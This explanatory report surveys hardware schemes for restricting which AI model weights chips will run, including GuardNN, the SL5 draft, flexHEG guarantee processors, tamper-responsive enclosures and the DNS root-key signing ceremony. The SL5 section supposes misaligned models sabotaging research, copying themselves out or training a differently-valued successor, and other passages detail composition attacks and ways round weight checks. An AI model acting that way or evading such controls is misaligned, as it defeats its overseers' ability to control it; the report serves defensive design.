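*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that protects and records its own work without relying on the host's software. The accelerator hashes the weights when it loads them, and also hashes the inputs and the sequence of instructions. It then signs these hashes, along with a hash of the output, using a key that only that chip holds. This lets a remote user verify which weights produced an answer.

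Memory protection slowed the accelerator only slightly. In a prototype on a reprogrammable chip, encrypting the memory reduced throughput by at most 3.1%. A simulated version that also checked the memory for tampering was about 5% slower than an unprotected accelerator on one image-recognition network.

GuardNN accepts any weights. It records an altered model as accurately as an approved one, and users can turn off the integrity checks when they start a session. To exclude unauthorized models, the chip would have to compare the hash with a signed list, stop if it found no match, and never let anyone skip this step. The check would be quick, since a machine can hash a terabyte of weights in under two minutes, and unlike DeepAttest's fingerprint, it would catch every change to the file. Ensuring that all the weights a chip uses go through the check would be harder.

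### The SL5 standard: signed code down to single operations

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of the RAND Corporation's security levels for model weights. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for this level, on behalf of a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. They plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

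The draft puts every machine that needs direct access to the protected weights into a weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connections. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings happen there. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying out the weights would take too long to be practical. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave, and programmers have to test and sign all code before it enters.

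As well as covering the firmware that a chip starts with, this rule requires accelerators in an enclave to check the signature on each operator, a small program that performs one step of a model's calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. The draft does not require a similar check on the weights that these operators use. It protects weights through secrecy, isolation and a requirement that two people approve sensitive operations on them.

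Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips do not meet even the rule on code. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the main processor's TEE, while the draft calls for the accelerator to isolate memory, verify code and resist physical attacks by itself. Closing these gaps will take years because engineers have to build the features in before a design goes to the factory. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge progress because NVIDIA's system is, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* points out, proprietary, complex and difficult to inspect.

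The draft treats misaligned AI models as insider threats because they might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. According to the draft, the defences against hostile states should also help against such models, but measures aimed specifically at them are left to later versions.

Those measures will matter because the draft is for companies that are close to automating AI research. It lets protected models write experiments and run them in confined machines on the wider network, outside the enclaves, using code that has not passed full human review. The signing rule for enclave accelerators does not apply to those machines. If they had enough computing power, a misaligned model could use an experiment to train a successor with different values without touching the protected weights.

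### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Signing each operator doesn't settle what someone can do with several of them together. Multiplying weights by an input and sending out the result are both normal steps in running a model. But suppose that a layer has this weight matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 5 |
| **Row 2** | 2 | 7 |

Multiplying the weight matrix by the input (1, 0) gives its first column, (3, 2), and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives its second, (5, 7). A host computer that could choose this layer's inputs and see its outputs could therefore read every weight using only signed operators.

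Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of misuse a composition attack and report that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They consider two remedies promising, one of which is for the chip to enforce an approved sequence of operations. The Huawei prototype by Dhar and colleagues does this by checking the operators against an authentication code that the model's supplier computes over them in the correct order.

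The other remedy is to merge many steps into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that the whole program cannot leak data. This needs no new hardware but makes the software harder to write. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for work done in an enclave. Inference repeats mostly the same steps for every request, but researchers who study or fine-tune a model often need to change them.

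### Signed code accepts unsigned weights

A chip handles weights like any other data, so a signed program for multiplying matrices will run with an altered copy's weights just as it does with the master version's. Enforcing the sequence of operations does not prevent this, because a model and its fine-tuned descendant normally perform the same operations in the same order and differ only in their weights. A chip that should run only authorized models therefore needs a separate rule for weights.

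Checking the file when a model starts is the easiest part. Large models are split across many accelerators, so each chip would need a signed hash of its own share. The chip would also have to hash that share itself, because otherwise the host could submit the approved file for checking and load a different one.

After loading the weights, the chip has to control every write to the memory that holds them. For inference this is simple in principle, because the weights do not change and the chip can lock them. Training changes nearly all the weights at every step, so a run with 100,000 steps produces 100,000 versions, whose hashes nobody can know or sign in advance. An authority could approve the starting weights, the training data and the code, then test the final version before signing it. Until then, the training machines would have to run unsigned weights. GuardNN counts how often the weights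 change during training, but it uses the count for memory encryption and does not check the changes.

Adapters avoid writing to the original weights at all. The common type adds the product of two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, to a weight matrix *W*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes

y = Wx + B(Ax)

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. An adapter with an inner width of 16 has 262,144, or 0.4% as many. Applying the adapter takes ordinary multiplications and an addition, which signed operators will perform. The chip would therefore have to check *A* and *B* as well as *W*.

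But the chip cannot tell from the numbers alone that *A* and *B* are weights. It also cannot require a signature on every matrix it multiplies, because some matrices don't exist until the model runs. Most language models use a step called attention, which multiplies matrices that the chip has just calculated from the user's text. If the host can choose which operations to run, it can label a forbidden model's weights as inputs and send them through the same operators.

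A stricter chip could accept only complete signed packages. Each package would contain the program, the hashes of all its weights and adapters, the order of operations, and a definition of the allowed inputs. For a language model, the only input might be a list of token numbers. The signed program would use each number to look up a row in a signed table, so a user could not supply a matrix for it to use as weights. A guard processor beside the accelerator could enforce the same rule.

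This would exclude unauthorized models, as long as the hardware resisted attack and the signed programs had no exploitable flaws. It would also make the chip much less useful, because its owner could not train a model, try a new architecture or run a weather simulation without getting a new package signed. A society might therefore build most of its chips for approved inference only, and keep a smaller number of general-purpose chips under close guard. Those chips could still create and run an altered model, so security would depend heavily on whoever guarded them.

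Encrypting weights can protect them from copying, but it doesn't by itself control which models a chip runs. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a chip for devices such as phones that decrypts weights only as they enter the accelerator. To show the need for it, Naskar used only administrator rights to copy all the weights of three small models from an NVIDIA Jetson computer's memory. In the design, which nobody has yet manufactured, a developer encrypts the model's key with the chip's public key and ties it to a particular signed application. This protects the weights from the device's owner. But any developer can use the public key to prepare a model, so the chip would also have to require an authority's signature to block unauthorized models.

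### Retrained copies and uncovered hardware

Someone who cannot copy a model's weights can still distill the model by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them. The imitation has different weights, so it doesn't have the original's hash or fingerprint. Partly for this reason, Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the assets that a company must protect.

The limit on data leaving a weight enclave shows how difficult that is. The draft does not yet set a figure. For a model that takes up 1 terabyte, and at about four bytes of text per token, some possible limits would work out as follows:

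| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy out the weights | Text that could leave each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 21.6 billion tokens |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 216 million tokens |
| 100 bytes per second | 317 years | 2.2 million tokens |

The middle limit would make stealing the weights very slow but would still let out a lot of training material. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. This would also give an imitator less to learn from. A company that sells access to its model faces a bigger problem, because its customers have to receive the answers.

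Distillation defeats confinement but does not by itself defeat exclusion. A chip that requires a signature would block the imitation, just as it would block a stolen file with one altered weight. The imitator needs hardware that accepts unsigned weights to train and run the imitation.

Even a small share of hardware outside the scheme could hold many copies. Holding a 1-terabyte model takes at least 13 H100 GPUs. Suppose there are 10 million accelerators with the same memory, and 1% of them are outside the scheme because they are too old, came from an uncooperative manufacturer or have been broken into. Those 100,000 chips could hold about 7,700 copies. If distillation produced a useful model one tenth as large, each copy would need only two chips, and the same hardware could hold 50,000.

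Smaller models do not need an accelerator. Zhang and colleagues ran their language models on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 GB of memory. Blocking models of that size would require controlling what runs on ordinary computers and phones as well as in data centers. A scheme that covers only accelerators could still restrict the largest models.

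## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: an auditable processor guarding each accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposal for a separate processor that could enforce rules on an accelerator even if the accelerator's designers built in no check of their own. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as davidad, originated the concept. In 2025, James Petrie and Onni Aarne led a three-part study of it for the British research agency ARIA. The study contains the fullest public design for enforcing rules on accelerators.

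Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, explain that major states are reluctant to limit their AI work without proof that their competitors are doing the same. Inspectors could provide proof, but they would see military and commercial secrets, and it would be very hard to find any whom all the major powers trust. The paper therefore proposes replacing inspectors with a device that every side can examine. The device would monitor an accelerator's work from inside a sealed case and report only whether the work had followed the rules. It could also stop work that broke them, which is the function a copy authority needs.

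### The only way in

The design in Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, has three main parts:

- The **guarantee processor** is a small general-purpose computer that compares the accelerator's work with the rules, signs statements about it, and can halt it.
- The **secure enclosure** is a sealed case around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor.
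- The **interlock** is a component on the accelerator's data path. All data and instructions have to pass through it, so the guarantee processor can read or block them.

Because the interlock controls the only way in, the guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, and outsiders need not trust the accelerator's secret internal design. The interlock also encrypts data leaving the enclosure so that only chosen devices can read it. The guarantee processors control the encryption keys, so they can identify which accelerators are working together. Each chip in a large cluster appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the traffic between chips shows what the whole job is.

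Engineers could build the interlock into a new accelerator or its memory. For existing machines, Petrie and Aarne favour adapting the network card, which Amazon already uses as a security boundary in its cloud. But in the Blackwell racks they describe, the cards that link racks to one another sit on one network and saved weights arrive through another, so an interlock on the first network alone could miss a model being loaded. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to hold the whole server, with a guard on every connection.

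### "Run only weights on this list"

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention devices that would run only particular models with particular safeguards, but they do not work through how such a rule would operate. The example below applies their components in a new way, and its details are not part of their proposal.

Suppose the master version takes up 1 terabyte and runs on 16 accelerators, each with its own guarantee processor and interlock. The list of permitted weights has an entry for this version. The entry contains a hash of the program, a hash of each accelerator's 62.5 GB share of the weights, and a definition of the allowed inputs. A permitted load would go as follows:

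1. The operator's server declares that it wants to run the master version, and which share will go to which accelerator.
2. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures and expiry date on its copy of the list and finds the entry.
3. The program and weights pass through the interlocks, which hash them on the way. At 10 GB per second, this takes about six seconds. The guarantee processors hold back the command to start computing.
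4. Every hash matches. The 16 guarantee processors confirm this to one another in signed messages and set up encrypted channels between their accelerators.
5. They release the start command. From then on, the interlocks admit only token numbers from users and traffic from the other 15 accelerators, so nobody can write new weights into memory.

Suppose another operator has fine-tuned a leaked copy, changing a single layer, and declares it as the master version. Fifteen shares match the list, but the sixteenth doesn't, so its guarantee processor withholds confirmation. None of the accelerators starts, and all of them clear their memory. The operator could try loading the genuine version and sending in the altered layer as user input, but the interlock would reject anything except token numbers. Declaring the job as a weather simulation would also fail, because the list contains no such program.

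This rule is easier to enforce than most because the chip only has to check whether a hash matches one on a list. Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip cannot recognize malicious use, which depends on what people do with the results. A list avoids this problem because the people who compile it make all the judgements.

To allow general computing as well, the guarantee processor would have to determine what each job is doing. Petrie and Aarne propose that the operator's software declare every operation and data transfer as it happens, while the guarantee processor recalculates a random sample of the results. If the declarations showed a job running a large language model, the rule could require the model's weights to match the list. Each accelerator would produce an estimated 10 kilobytes of records per second, or 1 gigabyte per second across a cluster of 100,000, so the devices would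 have to divide up the analysis.

Training needs a different rule, because it creates weights that nobody can list in advance. Petrie and Aarne describe how devices could enforce a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations behind a model. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate count for every accelerator whose work has influenced its data, and sends the log along with any results. Without separate counts, some operations could be counted twice. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back, A could add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, even though B's total already includes them. For a million accelerators, the log would take up about 30 megabytes.

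A developer could still stop a run at the limit and feed the result into a "new" run as ordinary data. To slow this down, the interlocks could delay large amounts of unexplained outside data. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a delay of three months, a total of 10^27 would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or more than two years.

This limit would slow the training of a powerful rival model but do little to prevent altered copies. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the limit. After a single three-month wait, someone with a leaked copy could alter it freely. To prevent that, auditors would have to approve any weights that enter the training machines.

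A similar device could limit how many copies run. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, suggests tradable tokens, like taxi medallions, that would each allow the holder to run one advanced agent, with perhaps 50,000 tokens worldwide. A token rule built into every accelerator would apply to any model, whereas a key service can count only the copies that need its key.

### What encryption costs and how long new chips take

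Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost of encryption as a share of an H100's own computing power. They assumed that AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects altered data, takes about 75 operations per byte. The H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations per second, so

share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
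|---|---|---|
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 GB per second | about 0.5% |
| NVLink, the fast links between GPUs | 900 GB per second | about 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB per second | about 11% |

The published PCIe formula repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the stated answer of 0.5% is right for 128 GB per second. All three figures are rough, and dedicated circuits might reduce the overhead. An enclosure that contains the memory avoids the largest overhead, because memory traffic never leaves it. It would also keep out an interposer like the one used in TEE.fail, as long as nobody could open the enclosure undetected.

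Replacing old chips is a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they expect the previous generation to remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started work at the end of 2026, guarded chips would displace the others between 2030 and 2034, well after Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

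The estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing quickly, and slower growth would lengthen it. Displaced chips could still run altered copies of a leading model. Adding guards to existing servers would be faster, and Petrie and Aarne think it could take 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward.

### Enclosures that record tampering and enclosures that react

An operator who can open the enclosure unnoticed can bypass the interlock or read the weights. A tamper-evident enclosure uses seals, locks and cameras, like those that guard nuclear material, to leave traces for an inspector to find. It probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and Petrie and Aarne aim for a version that existing data centers could adopt within one to three years. The enclosure can deter a state that wants to appear compliant, but it can't stop one that is ready to break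 the rules openly, or recover weights that a thief has already copied.

If the sensors in a tamper-responsive enclosure detect a break-in, the device erases its keys and data before the attacker can finish. The sensors measure the electrical properties of a fine conducting mesh in the walls, and detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. A battery keeps them running when the power is off.

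Erasing the keys protects the weights but leaves the attacker with a working, unguarded accelerator, so the device also has to disable the chip. Capacitors added to existing boards could send a destructive surge through it. New chips could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns intensely when ignited.

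A third type of enclosure derives the device's secret key from the physical properties of its own walls. Breaking a wall changes these properties and destroys the key, with no need for a battery. But generating the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. If the key's only other use is to decrypt firmware that every device shares, an attacker who obtains that firmware once could restart any number of opened chips.

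Accelerators are harder to seal than the small security modules that use such enclosures today. A B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. Accelerators also break down. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. One large enclosure with spare accelerators would need opening less often, but a break-in would expose more chips.

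Petrie and Aarne judge that nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. At the time of their study, only four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the relevant US standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

How much this matters depends on the cost of opening each enclosure, which they could not estimate. Suppose it costs $100,000, each enclosure holds one accelerator, and one copy of an altered model needs 13 accelerators. Running 1,000 copies would then cost $1.3 billion in break-ins alone, while stealing the master version could take only one $100,000 break-in. Confinement therefore needs much stronger enclosures than exclusion does.

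### Changing the list together

Developers will release new versions and find faults in old ones, so the list of approved versions has to change. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* approvers have signed it. Approving a harmful change therefore takes *k* dishonest approvers, and blocking a good one takes *n* − *k* + 1. With five approvers and *k* = 4, four would have to collude to authorize an altered version, but any two could block a new one. Thresholds can differ by type of change, so an authority might require four signatures to add a version but only two to remove one.

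Operators also have to install the updates. Each set of rules therefore expires, after three months in Aarne and Petrie's basic example, and the device locks if it has not received a new one. Dalrymple wants the rules to be updatable about every ten minutes, so that an authority could respond to an emergency. Isolated data centers could receive updates through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The link would therefore not give a dangerous model a new way to send anything out.

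If every approver must sign, one refusal could shut down all the accelerators when the current rules expire. An approver that had secretly defeated the guards on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips this way. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules.

After everyone has signed a new list that drops a faulty version, some approvers could still secretly extend the old list and keep running that version, because the accelerators in their data centers could not detect that a newer list existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension and having devices attest which rules they are using. The approvers' signing keys could also be kept in guarded devices that number every signature and will not sign conflicting updates.

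The approvers' power also worries the owners of the chips. Dalrymple's specification requires that the device never help anyone spy on an owner's data and that it block work only under published policies. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding a baseline of permissions that nobody can revoke, which might cover small-scale computing and specific models that authorities have signed as safe. This would be risky for a copy authority because, as they point out, a model's dangers may not become clear until long after its approval, and by then nobody could withdraw the approval.

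### Makers with opposed interests

All these rules depend on the guarantee processor matching its published design. A dishonest designer or factory could add a back door that accepts unlisted weights. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they think back doors in physical defences might be even harder to spot.

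Their first defence is openness. The guarantee processor can be small and simple, so its makers can publish the full design without revealing an accelerator's trade secrets. Experts from every side could then demand a reason for each design choice.

Inspectors would also take random samples of finished devices, test them and compare detailed images of the chips with the design. Sampling one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if 1,000 were altered, but only a 0.1% chance if just one was. Inspectors must then still recognize the alteration. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign devices to buyers at random, so that an attacker could not count on receiving the altered ones.

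The checks could also run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure might make them easier to scan. Users can also arrange the same logic in different ways, so a factory cannot easily predict which part of the chip to sabotage.

Finally, each device could contain several guarantee processors from different manufacturers. All of them would run the same instructions, and the device would compare their outputs. The number that must agree determines what a dishonest maker can do:

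| Arrangement | Dishonest processors needed to admit forbidden weights | Dishonest processors needed to block permitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three, with a majority deciding | 2 | 2 |
| Three that must all agree | 3 | 1 |

The component that compares the outputs must also be trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Rival blocs could also build the enclosures for each other's chips, since each wants to keep the other from breaking in. This exchange would not suit the guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a way to switch off its rival's chips in them.

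These defences work because the parties have opposed interests: American and Chinese reviewers each have strong reason to expose the other side's back doors. Countries outside both blocs can rely on the result as long as they trust the two not to collude. If one owner controls both factories, duplicate processors still catch accidental faults, but the owner can put the same back door in every processor. Two factories run by instances of the same AI model could have the same weakness, even if they belonged to different companies.

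The rivals also have to prefer the agreement to an open race. Aarne and Petrie model this choice for two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning a race is worth *U*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and the first bloc to defect otherwise wins with probability *w*, neither gains by defecting as long as

U × (1 − c) × w < 1

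With *U* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, defecting is worthwhile only if *w* is above 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold drops to 56%. These inputs are guesses, so the model shows only that an agreement could be stable.

Based on the same analysis, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement only to verify each other's work would probably be more stable than rules enforced by the chips. If one side notices the other cheating on a verification agreement, it can respond at once. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly breaks its own guards gains more, because its rivals' chips remain restricted. A copy authority that chose enforcement would face the same risk from anyone who found a flaw affecting many devices.

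### Prototypes, criticism and law up to late 2026

The whole system still has no public prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention one early prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail, which can help identify the type of work being done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and lack functional prototypes. In November, *WADJET* (2026) presented an architecture for authorizing whole jobs on accelerators built from FPGAs, which are much less powerful than the chips that run leading models.

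The April survey also criticizes the design for concentrating enforcement in one processor, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. For domestic regulation of cooperative companies, the survey favours repurposing the performance counters that accelerators already have. It recommends guarantee processors only for international agreements that need more assurance.

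Dalrymple originally imagined devices so secure that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible for early versions, which would need a register of owners and occasional physical inspections.

A prototype would cost little compared with AI data centers. Petrie and Aarne outline a program of $10 million to $100 million and estimate that its four main projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a three-year public program costing about $30 million, because they doubt that companies would develop the technology on their own. AI could shorten some of this work. Dalrymple expects it to greatly reduce the cost of proving mathematically that software has no exploitable bugs, but is less sure that engineers can secure hardware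 against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that building the hardware into accelerators would also require early cooperation from accelerator makers.

Petrie and colleagues had hoped that US export controls would create demand for these features. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required data centers in many countries, starting in 2026, to protect controlled models even from rogue employees with physical access. The US government announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework.

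## The DNS root key: who may sign, and how long signatures last

Anyone who approves lists of permitted weights has to keep a signing key secret for years while using it regularly. The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has depended on a key like this since 2010. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, publishes a detailed record of each use.

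### What the root key signs

DNS originally gave computers no way to tell a true answer from a forged one. The DNSSEC extension adds a chain of digital signatures. The root zone, the list at the top of the system, holds a signed hash of the key for .org. The .org key signs a hash of example.org's key, which signs that site's address. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, needs to know only the root's public key in advance. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, calls this key the single trust anchor of the whole system.

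CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the root zone uses two signing keys. The key-signing key (KSK), which an ICANN affiliate holds, signs only the list of the zone's current keys. The zone-signing key, which Verisign holds and replaces every three months, signs everything else. The KSK can therefore stay offline almost all the time.

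Despite this division, either party could forge an entry alone. Verisign could sign a false entry for .org, and anyone with the KSK could approve a zone-signing key of their own and do the same. Either would still have to get the false answer to a resolver.

### A signing ceremony

The KSK is kept at two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each site stores it in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it. According to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021), 14 volunteers from the internet community serve as crypto officers, and another seven hold cards for recovering a backup. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the quorum for activating a module at three of seven officers, none of whom may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. (IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root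 zone.)

About four times a year, the participants follow a script:

1. Verisign sends IANA the keys it will use in the next quarter, divided into nine overlapping periods.
2. At the site, staff open the safes and take out a hardware module and a laptop, which starts from a read-only disc. The officers unlock deposit boxes that hold their smart cards.
3. Three officers' cards activate the module.
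4. The laptop reads Verisign's file and displays its hash as a list of 32 words. A Verisign employee, whose identity the staff have checked, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares them with the screen.
5. If the words match, the module signs the nine lists of keys, and IANA sends the signatures to Verisign.

Step 4 protects against someone swapping the file on its way to the ceremony. Each word read aloud stands for one byte of the hash, so people can compare all 256 bits by listening.

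External auditors attend the ceremonies, and anyone can watch online. For the latest ceremony, on 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides footage from three cameras, the script with the participants' notes, the computer logs, and the laptop's operating system with its hash. Witnesses can check what the hardware security module signed, but they can't see inside it, so they couldn't tell if its random number generator had been weak when it created the key.

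The quorum also gives less physical protection than it seems to. The policy sets every smart card's PIN to 11223344 and publishes it, so an officer contributes only access to the card. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes while being filmed if the officers cannot attend in time. Staff who controlled the building could therefore use the key without the officers, though the guards, cameras and seals are meant to ensure that others would notice.

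### How long each signature lasts

A KSK signature is valid for at most 21 days and normally may not expire more than 180 days in the future. In the schedule CircleID printed for the last quarter of 2022, the final signature expired on 10 January 2023. If the 2026 schedule follows the same pattern, the November ceremony took place about eight weeks before the existing signatures expired. If the ceremony had failed, IANA would have had that long to repair the equipment or use the other site.

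Short signature lifetimes make a stolen zone-signing key less useful. Once Verisign has replaced the key, the thief needs a current KSK signature that still covers it. These signatures expire within three weeks, and the thief can't use the key after that unless they have also stolen signatures prepared for later in the quarter. A thief who has the KSK can make new signatures.

Signing further ahead makes the system easier to keep running but leaves more signatures to guard. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that one ceremony in April 2020, early in the pandemic, produced signatures for three quarters, as did the next, in February 2021. Under the current policy, IANA may sign this far ahead in an emergency but must store the later signatures securely until they come within the 180-day limit.

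An authority that signs expiring lists of permitted weights would face the same choice, as it would with leases on decryption keys.

### Choosing a quorum

A low quorum makes misuse easier, and a high one makes it easier to block all signing. Suppose that each of seven key holders has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when needed:

| Signers required, out of 7 | Chance that enough are dishonest to misuse the key | Chance that too few are available to sign |
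|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

The root key's quorum of three favours availability, which makes sense because staff, auditors and cameras also protect against misuse. Recovering the backup takes five of seven card holders because recovery should almost never happen.

These figures depend on the holders failing independently. The pandemic kept many officers at home at the same time, and AI key holders that run the same model could all be dishonest together. If their dishonesty were perfectly correlated, the chance of misuse would be 10% for any quorum.

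### The key change of October 2026

ICANN replaced the root key on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later, it announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plans to delete it in April.

This was only the second change since 2010. Wessels and Arends's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that ICANN postponed the first from 2017 to 2018. A change is slow because resolvers worldwide have to start trusting the new key before the old one stops signing. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes the usual procedure, in which the current key signs a list that includes its successor. A resolver begins to trust the successor after seeing it there for 30 days. This time ICANN published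 the new key 21 months in advance, and in July it reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the key.

IANA also prepared in case the key change failed. The logs of its August ceremony, *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), include one set of signatures for going ahead with the change, one for staying with the old key, and two for backing out.

Some systems did fail. Niiranen (2026) found in *ASUS missed the key* that an ASUS router's latest official firmware, published in August 2026, still trusted only the old key, so the router rejected genuine answers when signature checking was on. Reddit's main page loaded, but its images, which come from other addresses, did not. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption, but mentioned an administrator's report of undelivered email on servers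 running older versions of Ubuntu.

The owner of such a router can turn off signature checking until ASUS releases an update, but a chip that excludes unsigned weights must not give its owner that option. If 5% of a million accelerators missed a key change, 50,000 would reject every list signed with the new key. They would also reject the update that could repair them if it were signed only with the new key.

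Ageing hardware can also force a key change. IANA generated a successor key in 2023, but Arends explains that ICANN abandoned it because the type of hardware module that stored it was reaching the end of its life. The move to new modules led to the key now in use.

### Shares of a key and threshold signatures

The seven recovery cards use secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a certain number of shares can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. To split the key *d* = 7 into three shares, any two of which are enough, choose a random multiplier, say 3, and calculate with remainders after division by 23:

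f(x) = 7 + 3x

The shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Two points determine a straight line, so the first two holders can recover the key as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some line through that holder's point.

IANA splits the key that encrypts the backup in this way, so that any five of the seven shares can rebuild it. When the holders combine their shares, one device holds the complete key, and whoever controls that device could copy it. Each module also holds the whole signing key. The officers' cards control access to the signing key but don't contain parts of it.

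In threshold signing, the holders produce a signature without ever putting the key together. This is easiest to see with Schnorr signatures, whose main part is

s = k + e·d mod n

where *k* is a secret random number for this signature and *e* is a hash that depends on the message. Suppose that *e* = 5 and the first two holders pick random numbers 4 and 6.

- The first holder's contribution to the key is 2 × 10 = 20, so they calculate 4 + 5 × 20 = 104, which is **12** mod 23.
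- The second holder's contribution is −13, or 10 mod 23, so they calculate 6 + 5 × 10 = 56, which is **10** mod 23.

Adding the results gives *s* = 22. A single signer with *d* = 7 and *k* = 4 + 6 = 10 would get the same answer, because 10 + 5 × 7 = 45, which is 22 mod 23. Real protocols add steps to stop a dishonest holder from exploiting the choice of random numbers. One is FROST, which a research group of the Internet Research Task Force specified in RFC 9591 in 2024. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists, even at the start.

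Holders can refresh their shares without changing the public key. If they add 5x to the line above, the shares become 15, 0 and 8, and the first two still give 2 × 15 − 0 = 30, which is 7 mod 23. Combining an old first share with a new second share gives the wrong result, 2 × 10 − 0 = 20. A thief therefore has to steal enough shares between two refreshes.

Before the root was signed, the US government considered dividing control of the root key among several organizations. Its 2008 diagram *Proposed Process Flow No. 6* shows several root key operators, each with a share of the key. If a copy authority used threshold signing, a thief could not get the whole key by stealing one device. But the result is a single ordinary signature, which doesn't show which holders took part. Requiring several separate signatures would show who had approved an altered version.

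### Two failures with valid signatures

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company whose signature told browsers that a public key belonged to a particular website. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one covering Google's sites. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in and describes it in *Black Tulip* (2012). The signing keys were in hardware modules, but the modules were already active, so the intruder could get signatures by controlling the connected servers, without extracting the keys. IANA guards against this by locking its modules away between ceremonies.

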